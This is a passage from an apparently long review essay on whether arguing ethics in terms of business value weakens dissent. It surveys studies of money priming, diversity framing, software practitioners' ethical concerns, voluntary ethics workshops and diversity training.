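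Lodder and colleagues also excluded the word-completion task from Kouchaki and colleagues' second study, because completing the words could itself remind people of money. Their meta-analysis therefore does not cover the finding about the business decision frame, but that finding comes from a method with a poor record and would need a large preregistered replication before anyone relied on it.

Psychologists still use the method. *Junk Studies Pollute the Literature*, a 2024 post on the blog Replication Index, criticizes the continued publication of money-priming studies and calls social priming the poster child of junk science. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* (2025) again used scrambled sentences to remind people of money, with mostly young online participants in China.

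None of this refutes Rode and colleagues, who gave people explicit arguments rather than hidden cues. The claim that a glimpse of money corrupts people deserves very little weight, but the experiments on arguments should be judged separately.

### How business reasons affect the people a policy should help

The experiments so far studied decision-makers, while *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) studied the people a policy is supposed to benefit. Georgeac and Rattan first used an algorithm to classify how Fortune 500 companies justify diversity. Companies made the business case, that diversity improves performance, far more often than the fairness case, that diversity is the right thing to do.

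They then ran five experiments in which people read a company's reasons for valuing diversity and said how much they would expect to belong there.

| Participants | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | Lower expected belonging after the business case than after the fairness case, and less attraction to the company |
| Job seekers in science and engineering | 371 | The same pattern among women but not men |
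| Women in science and engineering | 509 | The same pattern, with social identity threat as the explanation |
| African American students | 480 | Lower expected belonging after the business case than after the fairness case or in a control group |
| A larger sample that included white participants | 1,019 | The result for African Americans held with a much smaller change of wording |

Social identity threat is the worry that other people will judge you by stereotypes about your group. In an interview with Time, Rattan explained that the business case for diversity sets off this worry. When a company says it wants women because they improve its results, it also tells them that it will watch their performance with their gender in mind.

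The fairness case had the same effect, but only about half as strongly, according to Carrier Management (2022). Rattan told the magazine that the best justification for diversity might be none at all. Some of the harm seems to come from giving any reason for including people who might have expected to be included anyway, which complicates the comparison between moral and business reasons.

*Disentangling the nuances of diversity ideologies* (2024) cites studies that link the business case for diversity to lower priority for minority job applicants and to wider gaps in graduation rates between white and Black students. But Catalyst's *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives* reports that the business and fairness cases both improve employees' experience of inclusion, though the fairness case has twice the effect. *Happy Talk*, an article in the Academy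 of Management Journal, also notes that employees often respond well to talk of diversity's value, including by supporting diversity programmes more and discriminating less.

The disagreement may be partly due to the different audiences. Employees can judge a company by how it has treated them, whereas Georgeac and Rattan's participants imagined a company they knew mainly from its statement. Still, Catalyst found that the fairness case did better, as did Georgeac and Rattan.

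A user might react similarly on learning that the messaging company protects her privacy because privacy keeps customers. She could reasonably wonder what the company will do if privacy stops keeping them. Georgeac and Rattan didn't study users, and they measured belonging rather than willingness to object. But their results suggest that product-value framing could weaken challenge before anyone raises a concern, if it discourages the people most likely to notice certain harms from joining the company.

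### How far the results apply to product teams

Filtering has the most direct support of the four mechanisms that critics propose. Participants in Rode and colleagues' study were choosier about unprofitable investments after hearing the business case, which suggests that business arguments can make an existing filter stricter.

The evidence for self-censorship is indirect. Professionals in the same study thought the business case would work better on companies than an appeal to responsibility, although it had not worked better on the professionals themselves. An engineer who shares this belief may keep a moral objection to herself when her manager would have listened. Mayer's slides also cite research showing that managers and employees tend not to use moral language when they try to influence each other. The experiments don't address translation or legitimation, since nobody tracked what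 happened to a concern after someone restated it, or whether a first approval made later objections harder.

How much of this applies to technology firms is less clear. Students and people role-playing managers have no budget to protect and may rely on a stereotype of how managers think. Rode and colleagues' professionals are more like product managers, but they judged a hypothetical company's investments in an online survey. Mayer and colleagues' 88 managers judged real requests from their own staff, but the study was a survey, and the researchers did not control which arguments the managers heard.

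Hafenbrädl and Waeger link fair market ideology to degrees in business, economics and law, so a product manager with a business degree may react differently from the engineers on her team.

Product teams also hear business reasons for years, while participants in these experiments heard them once. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or one more argument might change little because everyone in the company already thinks this way. In that case, an experiment inside a technology firm could find no difference between its groups even if years of business talk had done great harm.

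The requests were different too. A manager who turns down a green investment saves money and carries on as before, but accepting the engineer's objection to the mood feature means the manager has to give up a product her team has been building. Business and moral arguments might both fail to persuade her, or a moral argument might be the only kind available.

The experiments also measured how arguments affect listeners, whereas much of the worry about co-optation concerns the speakers. To study the speakers, researchers would have to assign ethics staff to make either moral or business arguments for several months, then see which concerns they still raised.

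## Surveys and team studies of practitioners who question what is built

Most people who build software have no ethics role, so nobody expects them to show that ethics adds value to a product. That makes them a useful comparison with ethics staff. If they also find it hard to question a product's direction, having to argue from product value can't be the only obstacle.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited participants through Twitter, programming message boards, the Stack Overflow blog, a developer meetup and chat channels about software ethics. Respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average. Few interviewees had worked for the largest technology companies, and many were contractors or wrote software for businesses in other industries.

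The researchers deliberately left "ethics" undefined. They asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, so respondents could object to a product's existence or to its error rates. Seventeen people mentioned military uses, the most common concern, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

### From a faulty crane to a whole industry

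Widder and colleagues sort the concerns by how much of an organisation's plans they call into question. The narrowest concerns are about bugs. One engineer noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. Several crane accidents had been widely reported, so his company took the problem seriously and traced it to a data entry error.

Other concerns were about features that someone had asked for. On another job, the same engineer had to write code that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have denied some people flood insurance. He suggested that the software mark properties near the boundary for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

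Some people objected to whole products. A contractor at a marketing firm had to build a model that would find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt. As with the mood feature, greater accuracy would only have made the problem worse. The broadest concerns were about the purpose of an organisation or industry. An engineer at a payday lender said his objection was "not really a concern you can raise", because he would have been asking the founders to close the business.

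Concerns about an organisation's basic goals were harder to resolve than narrow ones, as critics of product-value framing would expect. But narrow concerns often went unresolved too. The insurance problem could have been fixed within the project, and the engineer had a fix ready. A woman who worked on virtual reality suggested letting people operate her product with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. Her suggestion would have made the product better for more people, so a good argument from quality can fail when customers aren't demanding the change.

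### Acting on a concern

One machine learning researcher did change a project's direction. His team was working on facial identification, which determines who is in a picture, and every use he could think of was ethically problematic. He raised bias and surveillance with his managers, but he also told them that the team was understaffed and should try something easier. The project moved to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

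Defenders of product-value framing need cases like this one, in which a practical argument helped get a team to drop a purpose he thought was wrong. But we have only his account of why the managers agreed, and if staffing persuaded them, they could return to identification after hiring more people.

Others refused outright. An engineer working on hospital software thought a rushed update would put patients at risk, and told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Someone else, ordered to build a system for getting past spam filters, quietly built a bad one on purpose. Such sabotage may protect the public, but it does little to challenge the company's direction, since nobody at the company hears the objection or has to answer it.

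Many people left or turned down jobs, and leaving sometimes stopped a project. A contractor heard that his client had cancelled the project after he resigned, and another interviewee thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else there was very good at software development. But one person who refused a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and wished he had taken the work and done it badly.

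Hardly anyone in the study mentioned unions, despite public protests by employees at a few large technology companies. One interviewee had tried to organise a union on his own.

### Money, visas and friendly bosses

What people could do depended a good deal on whether they could afford to lose their jobs. One interviewee found it easier to act because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another pointed out that Indian engineers in the US on H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs and can't find new ones very quickly. Ethics staff report similar risks to their careers, and a director told one interviewee in the aid sector that his career there was pretty much over.

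Both hostile and friendly managers made it harder to speak up. One respondent found it hard because the boss was "a friendly chap", and an interviewee found it easier to object when he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion of him. This is a problem for any ethics programme that relies on good relations with product teams.

Widder and colleagues conclude that helping practitioners notice ethical problems isn't enough, because many already notice them but lack the power to do anything about them. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a synthesis of earlier research, also lists "power to act" among four common barriers. Most of these obstacles would exist even if nobody had ever made a business case for ethics. This lends some support to the view that people argue from product value because they lack power, and weakens the claim that making this argument caused their lack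 of power.

The study doesn't show how common these concerns and responses are. People volunteered because they had a concern to report, and those who had resigned or confronted a manager may have been more eager to talk than those who had kept working without objecting. So although 17 of the 115 participants mentioned military work, we can't conclude that 15% of software engineers are worried about it.

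### License to critique

People who share a concern may not know it, because they never discuss it at work. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied how teams decide which ethical concerns are acceptable to raise. They borrow the term "license to critique" from research on corporate sustainability standards. A standard makes the concerns it lists legitimate, but it can make others seem illegitimate. A license to critique deliberately permits people to raise those other concerns.

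The researchers recruited 16 people in four teams whose members already knew each other. Three of the teams worked at two multinational companies, and the fourth was an activist group that campaigned about policing and prison technology. Each team spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game in which players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a user or event, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game compared with ethics discussions at work.

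People at work often set a concern aside by calling it out of scope, which is easier than calling it wrong because they don't have to argue with the colleague who raised it. Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases, and when time was short, people discussed whatever seemed most relevant. One participant said that when colleagues tried to discuss how large language models affect the climate, the reply was that the company had told them to use the models, so they were using them.

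The companies' own ethics procedures narrowed the discussion too. One participant described internal tools with a set of questions for anyone interested in building a system or model. Such questions can cover the data and the people affected thoroughly but still presuppose that the team will build it. Conversations also tended to jump to technical solutions, even on teams whose job was to assess products for ethical problems.

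Another participant said that a big enough problem stopped being an ethical question and became a product question. This is translation, one of the four mechanisms critics describe, but people here seem to have used it to give a concern more weight, as calling something ethical could be a way to minimize it.

Who was in the room also affected what people were willing to say. One woman had heard that she was too negative at work, and was trying to disagree only about the things she felt most strongly about. Another participant said she would talk about worker exploitation with her peers but not in front of managers. However, the one team that played with its manager present said they spoke freely.

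The activists had no product to launch, but they still felt somewhat constrained. Some doubted their right to criticise AI without an engineering background, and one wanted to joke more but felt she had to be suitably critical.

### What a game can change

The game widened the discussion. When one engineer drew a card reading "Random Crashes", he told his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, although the team had often discussed safety.

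People spoke freely in the game because what they said had no consequences. A participant who had run other hypothetical exercises had found that people became defensive and stopped listing things that could go wrong once the conversation turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that such games change products directly, but they think a game may help more slowly by showing people which of their colleagues share their doubts. One participant said the game had helped her see who her allies were "in this fight".

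A card game about locusts lets players question anything but gives them no way to act on their questions. Google's Moral Imagination workshops have nearly the opposite problem, since commitments that fit a team's plans are easier to act on but less likely to involve questioning the project.

Nobody followed up with the four teams, so the doubt about products and the hope about allies rest mainly on what people said soon after playing. These teams were probably more open than most, because others refused to take part, saying their work was too sensitive. Still, allies could matter a great deal to someone like the engineer in the mood case, because eight people threatening to leave are much harder for a manager to ignore than one.

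### Which practitioners say they are heard

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about ethical issues at their companies. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. About 57% said their employer's software raised at least some ethical issues. Of the 181 who answered a question about their own work, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

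Of those who had reported ethical issues, 61% felt that their employer valued their opinions on such issues. A quarter could rarely or never intervene. Among those who answered a question about sharing their views with senior colleagues, 27% said that doing so rarely or never influenced the final product.

These answers are more hopeful than the stories Widder and colleagues collected, but the two groups may have had different things in mind. Olson and colleagues gave people a list of ethical issues, and respondents most often described privacy, accessibility and accountability. Someone who got a colour scheme changed for users with poor eyesight could truthfully say she had influenced the product. A few people raised larger matters, such as software their employers were developing for countries known for mistreating minorities, but the survey had no separate question about a product's purpose.

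People who often shared their views with senior colleagues were more likely to say this influenced the product (a rank correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Olson and colleagues think people who find themselves ignored may speak up less, which is close to the self-censorship critics describe. But influential people may also speak more because they expect to be heard.

Surprisingly, women felt valued more often than men, and Black respondents more often than white respondents. Both groups also reported raising ethical issues with senior colleagues more often or having more influence when they did. These results seem to contradict the experience of the woman in the game study who held back her disagreements.

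The survey's two largest groups were 62 white men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, so the researchers could not separate the effects of race, gender and country. Many respondents were South African, and Olson and colleagues suggest that their answers reflect both Ubuntu, a philosophy that stresses shared moral responsibility, and a style of corporate governance that gives employees more of a voice. If they are right, the finding has more to do with how companies are run than with who works there.

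### Regret and compliance in Silicon Valley

A larger survey suggests that practitioners often go along with things they dislike. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025; journal version 2026) surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by creating a security feature that could be used for surveillance. 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

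The 74% figure is less damning than it looks. Some respondents may have pictured an ordinary security feature that a government might one day misuse. One answer option was to build it "without significant objection", so others in the 74% presumably meant to object first. The 26% also combines refusing with escalating, which are quite different responses. The question was hypothetical, so respondents did not risk disappointing a real manager.

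In the same survey, 38% of developers at small start-ups thought their product was currently doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. The gap could mean that large firms, which are more likely to have ethics programmes, teach their staff not to question the product, as critics of corporate ethics might argue. It could also mean that large firms' products do less harm on balance, or that their employees are more careful about what they admit. Miklian and Hoelscher did not ask about ethics programmes, and they describe their results as exploratory.

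Olson and colleagues come a little closer to testing product-value framing, because they asked what companies cared about most when developing new features. People whose companies put investors' expectations first reported more ethical issues than those whose companies put quality first. Of the 25 people in the investor group, 14 said that this priority interfered with ethics. So it may matter which kind of product value an ethics employee appeals to, since prioritizing quality seems to conflict less with ethics than prioritizing investors' expectations does. But the paper gives identical test statistics for two different comparisons here, so one of them may be a copying error. People at companies that talk about quality may also be less inclined to describe a problem as ethical.

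### Passing responsibility on

Some practitioners raise no objection because they think the question is someone else's responsibility. *Who Should Act?* (Popova and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of talking about responsibility. According to *Power, Ethics, and Resistance in Tech Work*, a journal club's summary of the paper, people who take an "I-stance" accept responsibility personally and often find it a strain. In a "we-stance", the team or organisation is responsible, which can mean that nobody in particular is. In a "they-stance", people leave responsibility to outsiders such as ethicists or users. The same person may move between all three.

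The they-stance points to a drawback of having ethics staff. In the game study, one participant said that ethical issues weren't his job because a specialist committee and a member of his team dealt with them. If ethics staff think that product managers should decide, as some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did, employees can pass a question about direction around the company without anyone having to answer it.

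*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study, separates displaced responsibility from what it calls constrained action. A technology developer who thought ethics was up to whoever applied the technology had displaced responsibility. In constrained action, people reach an ethical judgement but their institution gives them no way to act on it, as with the engineer in the mood case. Both kinds of people will say in a survey that they did nothing. More power would help those whose action is constrained, but not those who have displaced responsibility, because they would have no objection to raise.

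### What a measure would count

These studies cover different things, such as concerns, regret, feeling valued or what people would do in a hypothetical case. Almost all the data are self-reported, and nobody checked the answers against what happened to the product. None of the studies measures the capacity to challenge as a whole, but some of their questions could be adapted.

| What to count over a year | Closest existing question | What it leaves out |
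|---|---|---|
| Doubts about whether to build a product | Widder and colleagues asked for any ethical concern people had ever had | How common such doubts are |
| Doubts raised with someone who could change the decision | Olson and colleagues asked how often people shared views with senior colleagues | Whether the view was about a flaw or the product's purpose |
| Replies that gave reasons | Olson and colleagues asked whether people felt their opinions were valued | Whether anyone answered the objection |
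| Products narrowed, redirected or stopped | Olson and colleagues asked how often shared views influenced the product | How large the change was |
| Harm to the person who objected | Widder and colleagues asked what made it harder to act | How colleagues who kept quiet fared |

The first row matters most, because without it a company whose employees are afraid to speak can look responsive. Suppose that two companies each have 40 practitioners who doubt that a product should exist. At the first, 30 say so and 6 of them get the product changed. At the second, only 5 dare to speak and 3 succeed. Among practitioners who spoke up, the success rate is 20% at the first company and 60% at the second. Among all who had doubts, it is 15% at the first and 7.5% at the second.

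An objector may be wrong, so a rejected objection shouldn't automatically count against a company. The measure therefore needs to record whether anyone gave reasons. It should also include people who have left, because resignation was a common response to the most serious concerns. Someone other than the employer should collect the answers. Olson and colleagues made most of their questions optional because many respondents had probably signed non-disclosure agreements.

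The questions could also measure how far an objection goes. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, students say whether concern for the environment would lead them to avoid particular teams or a whole company. They answer once for themselves and once for their field. Asking practitioners about both themselves and their field would show whether people keep quiet because they wrongly think nobody agrees with them.

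A high score would not prove that a company makes products the public wants. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public, so developers with more power might push for things most people would oppose.

To test product-value framing, researchers would also have to ask whether each team's ethics work has to show a business benefit. If people on teams with this requirement raised fewer doubts about direction, critics would have some evidence, but companies that impose it may also give their staff the least power. Measuring the same teams before and after a company introduced the requirement would be more convincing.

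## Whether voluntary participation protects practitioners

Practitioners who doubt a product often lack the power to act on their doubts. A company can at least give them somewhere to raise those doubts, such as a voluntary workshop. Lange and colleagues think voluntary attendance may partly protect Google's workshops from co-optation. Whether it does depends on what people are free to do once they have agreed to attend.

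### Five freedoms

People who call an ethics activity voluntary may have any of five freedoms in mind. For the engineer who doubts that the mood feature should exist, they would be the freedom to:

1. attend the activity or stay away, with nobody holding either choice against her;
2. speak openly once she is there, including in front of her manager;
3. set the agenda, so that the group discusses whether to build the feature even if the organisers planned to discuss error rates;
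4. affect the decision, because what she says reaches someone who can change the product's objective and might do so;
5. dissent without a penalty to her pay, her next project or her standing with colleagues.

Choosing to attend gives a practitioner control only over whether she takes part. Her ability to challenge decisions depends on other conditions, each of which the company can grant or withhold separately. The card game that Widder and colleagues tested let players say almost anything, but nobody had to act on what they said. By contrast, a privacy lawyer who is required to attend every launch review can hold up a launch.

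Someone else may decide whether a practitioner participates. If a product manager responds to an invitation on behalf of the whole team, an engineer on that team is expected to attend if the manager accepts and can't attend if the manager declines.

### The case for letting teams choose

Google's Moral Imagination workshops are voluntary, and the company doesn't use them to check compliance. Lange and colleagues designed them this way because people become defensive when they feel someone is imposing ethics on them. A team that has asked for a workshop already shares some purpose with the facilitators and has reason to think the workshop is for its own benefit.

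The facilitators had seen that participants who regarded ethics as a brake on innovation had often just come from a mandatory ethics training or an ethics review of their work. They had found it disappointing or received recommendations they couldn't apply. This is some evidence against compulsory ethics, although bad training and useless advice might have annoyed them just as much if they had volunteered.

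Voluntary participation may also make it easier to speak openly. Some participants feared that the facilitators had power over their project, and the facilitators heard the question "Are you going to block us for saying this?" If the workshop has no authority over the launch, the facilitators can truthfully answer no, but they also can't block a product that nobody should build.

Participants told Lange and colleagues that teams also expected more from a workshop because they had chosen to spend time on it. Facilitators who depend on volunteers therefore have a reason to make the workshop useful, though teams may judge its usefulness by how much it helps their product.

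### Limits of choice at Google

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the choice to participate sometimes meant little. Some participants felt that the workshop was done to them, because coworkers had signed up without asking them or because circumstances had changed before it took place. The problem was most noticeable in groups of 20 or more, which also tended to make more superficial commitments. The recommended size is 8 to 16.

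Facilitators try to confirm beforehand that the team wants to take part, but they usually ask the person who requested the workshop, who may not know that colleagues feel pressured to attend. Teams also sign up for reasons that have little to do with ethics, including curiosity, team-building and social pressure. An engineer who comes because everyone else is coming has little real choice.

Choosing to attend does not remove hierarchy either. Lange and colleagues observe that when a senior person starts the process, that endorsement may increase their dominance of the discussion. A manager who brought the workshop to the team can seem to own it, so that a junior engineer who questions the project is also spoiling the manager's event. In this respect, speaking up might be easier in a workshop that the company requires everyone to attend.

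Some people who attended voluntarily still thought the ethical questions were the responsibility of managers, lawyers or users. Lange and colleagues attribute this to professional training, which a single decision to attend doesn't undo.

Because participation was voluntary, teams could also postpone workshops. Those approaching a major launch or short of resources tended to do so, unless someone on the team pointed out the possible consequences of an ethical failure. According to Lange and colleagues, teams postponed "exactly when it mattered most". Few would have dropped the product by that stage, but a workshop might still have caught a serious flaw.

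Lange and colleagues have no data on teams that declined to take part, so their findings may leave out the most resistant teams. They warn against applying the findings to mandatory programmes. All 24 types of failure they describe occurred among teams that were already fairly open to ethics.

Voluntary participation may not give practitioners even partial protection from co-optation, because the team lead who requests a workshop is usually accountable for meeting management's aims. Letting the lead choose whether to hold one does more to protect the team from outside ethicists than to protect engineers from the lead.

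### Judging a workshop by its volunteers

Voluntary programmes can look more successful than they are. Suppose a company offers a workshop to its 100 product teams, and the workshop succeeds if it gets a team to discuss seriously whether its product should exist. Twenty teams are receptive to this kind of discussion, and 15 of them attend, along with 5 of the other 80. If the workshop succeeds with 80% of receptive teams and 20% of the rest, its success rate is 65% among the teams that attend, but would be only 32% if every team attended.

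| | Teams | Teams that attend | Successes among those that attend | Successes if every team attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 20 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Other | 80 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 13 (65%) | 32 (32%) |

The company could truthfully report that 65% of its workshops succeeded, but the figure would be 32% if every team attended and responded as its group does here. The 65% also doesn't show that the workshops caused the discussions, since receptive teams might have had them anyway.

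The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams willing to work with ethics staff often included people who were already interested in ethics or fairness and had time to help.

The example leaves open whether attendance should be compulsory. Requiring all 100 teams to attend would produce 32 successes instead of 13, and compulsion would do worse than choice only if resentment cut both success rates by more than about 60%. But the company would have to run five times as many workshops, and Google's facilitators ran just over 70 in about six years. If there were room for only 20 teams, choosing them at random would produce about 6 successes, compared with 13 from volunteers. A company could also reserve some places for the teams whose products could do the most harm, whatever those teams think of ethics.

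### Optional reviews that became compulsory

Some of the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study began with optional pre-release ethics reviews. Ethics staff had to persuade product teams to come, which one interviewee described as "banging on virtual doors". The ethics staff later made the reviews compulsory, with support from company leaders. Starting gradually gave them time to learn what worked and gave product teams time to get used to the idea.

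At companies with established reviews, product teams had to produce documents such as risk assessments and fairness measurements, and particular people had to approve each stage of the release. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before a release and leave less urgent ones for later. Teams knew a review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms in advance.

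This gave ethics staff more influence over products than an invitation would have, including over products whose makers would never have volunteered. It helped the engineer in the mood case much less. Reviewers judge whether a product is ready for release, and the review gives power to them rather than to members of the team. Product teams also generally kept the final decision, even where release procedures were well defined.

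People can also find ways around a compulsory procedure. *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016) gives an example from hiring. A new human resources director at a food company found that white managers made strangers, most of them from minorities, take a test for supervisors' jobs but hired white friends without testing them. A product manager could similarly avoid an ethics review by describing a new feature as a minor update.

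### Mandatory and voluntary diversity training

The most extensive comparison of mandatory and voluntary participation at work concerns diversity training. Dobbin and Kalev report that five years after US companies introduced mandatory training for managers, the share of Black women in management had fallen by 9% on average, and the shares of Asian-American men and women by 4% to 5%. The shares of white women, Black men and Hispanic managers had not risen. After voluntary training, the shares of Black men, Hispanic men, and Asian-American men and women rose by 9% to 13%.

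These are relative changes. Black women held about 1.8% of management jobs in the average workplace in 2002, so a 9% fall would leave them with about 1.6%.

Dobbin and Kalev explain this by arguing that people resist attempts to control them, whereas volunteers conclude from attending that they must support diversity. They cite a University of Toronto experiment in which white participants read a leaflet criticising prejudice against Black people. Participants who felt pressure to agree became more biased, and those who felt free to choose became less biased.

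In the working paper *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, Kalev and Dobbin analysed about 800 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined employers' annual staff figures with interviews about when each diversity programme began to measure how the make-up of management changed after training started, allowing for factors such as company size, lawsuits and the local labour market. The table lists the statistically significant changes.

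| Training for managers | Share of management rose | Share of management fell |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Black men, Hispanic men, Asian-American men and women | None |
| Mandatory, all kinds | None | Black women, Asian-American women |
| Mandatory, cultural content only | White women, Black men, Hispanic men, Asian-American men | White men |
| Mandatory, legal and cultural content | None | Black men and women, Asian-American men |
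| Mandatory, legal content only | White men | White women, Black women, Asian-American women |

The content of the training mattered, as well as whether it was mandatory. Cultural training typically covered the business advantages of good communication between groups, and it worked well even when managers had to attend. Kalev and Dobbin argue that managers identify with business goals and so are less likely to resent a requirement that serves those goals. They also found that mandatory training had no harmful effects at companies with federal contracts, where managers could see diversity as a way to keep an important client.

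These findings support product-value framing, because a business reason seems to have made people more willing to accept a requirement. But managers can promote more women without giving up anything the company sells, so the findings provide little evidence about what would happen if a requirement led a team to doubt its own product.

The evidence for voluntary training is weaker than it looks from the percentages. About 80% of the manager programmes were mandatory, which leaves roughly 35 to 50 workplaces with voluntary ones, too few for Kalev and Dobbin to break down by content. Employers also didn't choose at random whether to make training voluntary. A company whose managers already supported diversity may have been more comfortable letting them decide whether to attend.

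Kalev and Dobbin tried to rule out such explanations. The results held when they compared only companies that had adopted the same kind of programme at different times, and when they excluded companies that had started training within five years of a discrimination lawsuit. They also tested for changes already under way before the training and found a few warning signs, but the overall pattern remained.

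Other researchers have found less difference between mandatory and voluntary training. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (2025) combines 12 studies of what people did at work after training. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations for the seven voluntary programmes and 0.09 for the three mandatory ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants planned what they would do afterwards in four of the voluntary programmes but only one of the mandatory ones. Programmes with such planning had larger effects, so planning may explain part of the gap. This is also weak evidence for having teams write commitments at the end of a workshop.

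Nearly all the benefit in those studies appeared in trainees' reports of their own behaviour. In the two studies that relied only on other evidence, the average effect was close to zero. One of these, *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019), tested a voluntary online course at a large international organisation and found some change in attitudes but only limited change in behaviour.

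Accounts of an earlier, much larger analysis conflict. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, 2016) combined 260 samples. A summary from the University at Buffalo (2017), where Bezrukova works, reported that training was most effective when mandatory. But according to the 2025 analysis, the 2016 study found no significant difference in what people learned from mandatory and voluntary training. The 2016 abstract links better results to longer training, to combining it with other initiatives and to teaching both awareness and skills, but doesn't mention attendance. The claim that mandatory training works better therefore looks weak.

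These averages don't address a good argument for compulsion. After Texaco settled a race discrimination case in 1997, a court-appointed task force urged the company to make continuing training mandatory, because the people who needed it most might be the least likely to volunteer. Kalev and Dobbin think the company should ignore this advice, since mandatory training often backfires. Both may be right, in which case the people who most need training are hard to reach either way. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) also write that training meant to reduce hostility between groups typically fails.

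None of this research measured whether employees could challenge their employer. At most, it suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from ordering people to reflect, especially if it presents the order as protection against lawsuits.

### How choice can produce consent

Choice can also make people less likely to object. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), the sociologist Michael Burawoy drew on his time as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine factory to ask why workers worked as hard as they did, rather than why they didn't work harder. Part of their pay depended on output, and they treated reaching their targets as a game, which they called "making out". They decided when to push and when to hold back, and the game made a dull shift pass faster. Burawoy argued that by playing the game, they also consented to its rules, under which management ran the factory and the owners kept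 the profit.

An ethics workshop can offer similar choices. The mood team might choose which values to discuss and which commitments to write, on the assumption that the feature will go ahead. Making those choices may leave team members more attached to the feature than being given a list of rules would.

According to Dobbin and Kalev, people who act in support of a view tend to move towards it, so managers who volunteer to recruit women or minorities often become champions of diversity. In the same way, an engineer who helps to write ethical commitments for a product may come to feel that she has approved it. She may also come to see herself as someone who speaks up about ethics, which would make her more likely to object next time.

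Burawoy's argument applies less well if the rules are open to discussion. The machine operators he studied weren't asked whether their factory should make engines, while Google's facilitators do invite teams to consider abandoning their aims. His theory is also hard to test, because a contented team could have consented without noticing or could simply agree with the project. A better test would be whether people who choose their own commitments later raise fewer doubts about the project's direction than people who are assigned them.

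### Unpaid ethics work

Voluntary work is often also unpaid. Five of Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 interviewees did ethics work as contractors or volunteers. Volunteers and contractors sometimes filled essential roles that the company had not resourced adequately. At one company, after a senior full-time AI ethics employee was laid off, an interviewee was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

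Paid engineers and researchers also did extra work, building relationships with product teams outside their formal duties because they might not otherwise hear about a product in time. One interviewee decided, "I'm going to just make this my problem right now", and started a workshop programme.

Suppose an engineer spends three hours a week on ethics work that isn't part of her job. Over 46 working weeks, that is 138 hours, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work. A colleague who spends those hours on a launch will have more to show when the company decides on promotions. The engineer volunteered freely, but she is still at a disadvantage, even if nobody meant to punish her. People with young children or insecure jobs may not be able to volunteer at all.

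One advantage of unpaid ethics work is that the company can't threaten to cut its budget, since it has none. But when an engineer volunteers, her manager still controls her main job, and the ethics work stops when she gets tired. The obvious remedy is to count the hours as part of her workload, but a manager who pays for them will probably ask what the product gained, and she would then have to defend her ethics work in terms of product value.

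### A duty to respond

A company could let people choose whether to reflect but require decision-makers to answer the questions they raise. Anyone working on the mood feature could send a question about its purpose to the executive who approved it. The executive could still go ahead with the feature, but would have to reply in writing, with reasons, before the next planning round or the launch, whichever came first. Someone outside the product team would keep the questions and answers.

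Dobbin and Kalev give some reason to think that having to explain a decision can change it. In an Israeli experiment, trainee teachers graded identical essays that carried either Ashkenazic (European Jewish) or Sephardic (African or Asian Jewish) names. The essays with Ashkenazic names averaged a B, and those with Sephardic names averaged a D. The gap disappeared when the trainees expected to discuss their grades with peers. One company had been giving Black employees smaller raises than white employees with the same job titles and performance ratings. After it posted each unit's average ratings and raises by race and gender, the gap almost vanished.

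Diversity task forces come closer to the combined rule. Chief executives usually invite department heads to volunteer. Members study the company's figures every quarter or two, take solutions back to their departments and notice which colleagues aren't helping. Kalev and Dobbin found that these task forces had stronger and more consistent effects than even the best-designed training.

In all these cases people could see what a fair result would look like, such as equal grades for equal essays. An executive who has to justify the mood feature has no such standard and could reply that users will enjoy a more personal app. The duty would give the engineer some power over the agenda, since somebody would have to consider her question. She would influence the decision only if the executive struggled to write a convincing answer or worried about who might read it later.

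Replies could also become a formality. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies' emphasis on privacy documents and procedures has produced weak protection for users. To guard against this, a company could count how often executives accept that a concern is serious and proceed anyway. For fairness metrics, Ahlawat and colleagues similarly suggest recording how often a product change crosses a warning threshold and still gets approval. Outsiders could at least use such a record to see the refusals that self-censorship hides.

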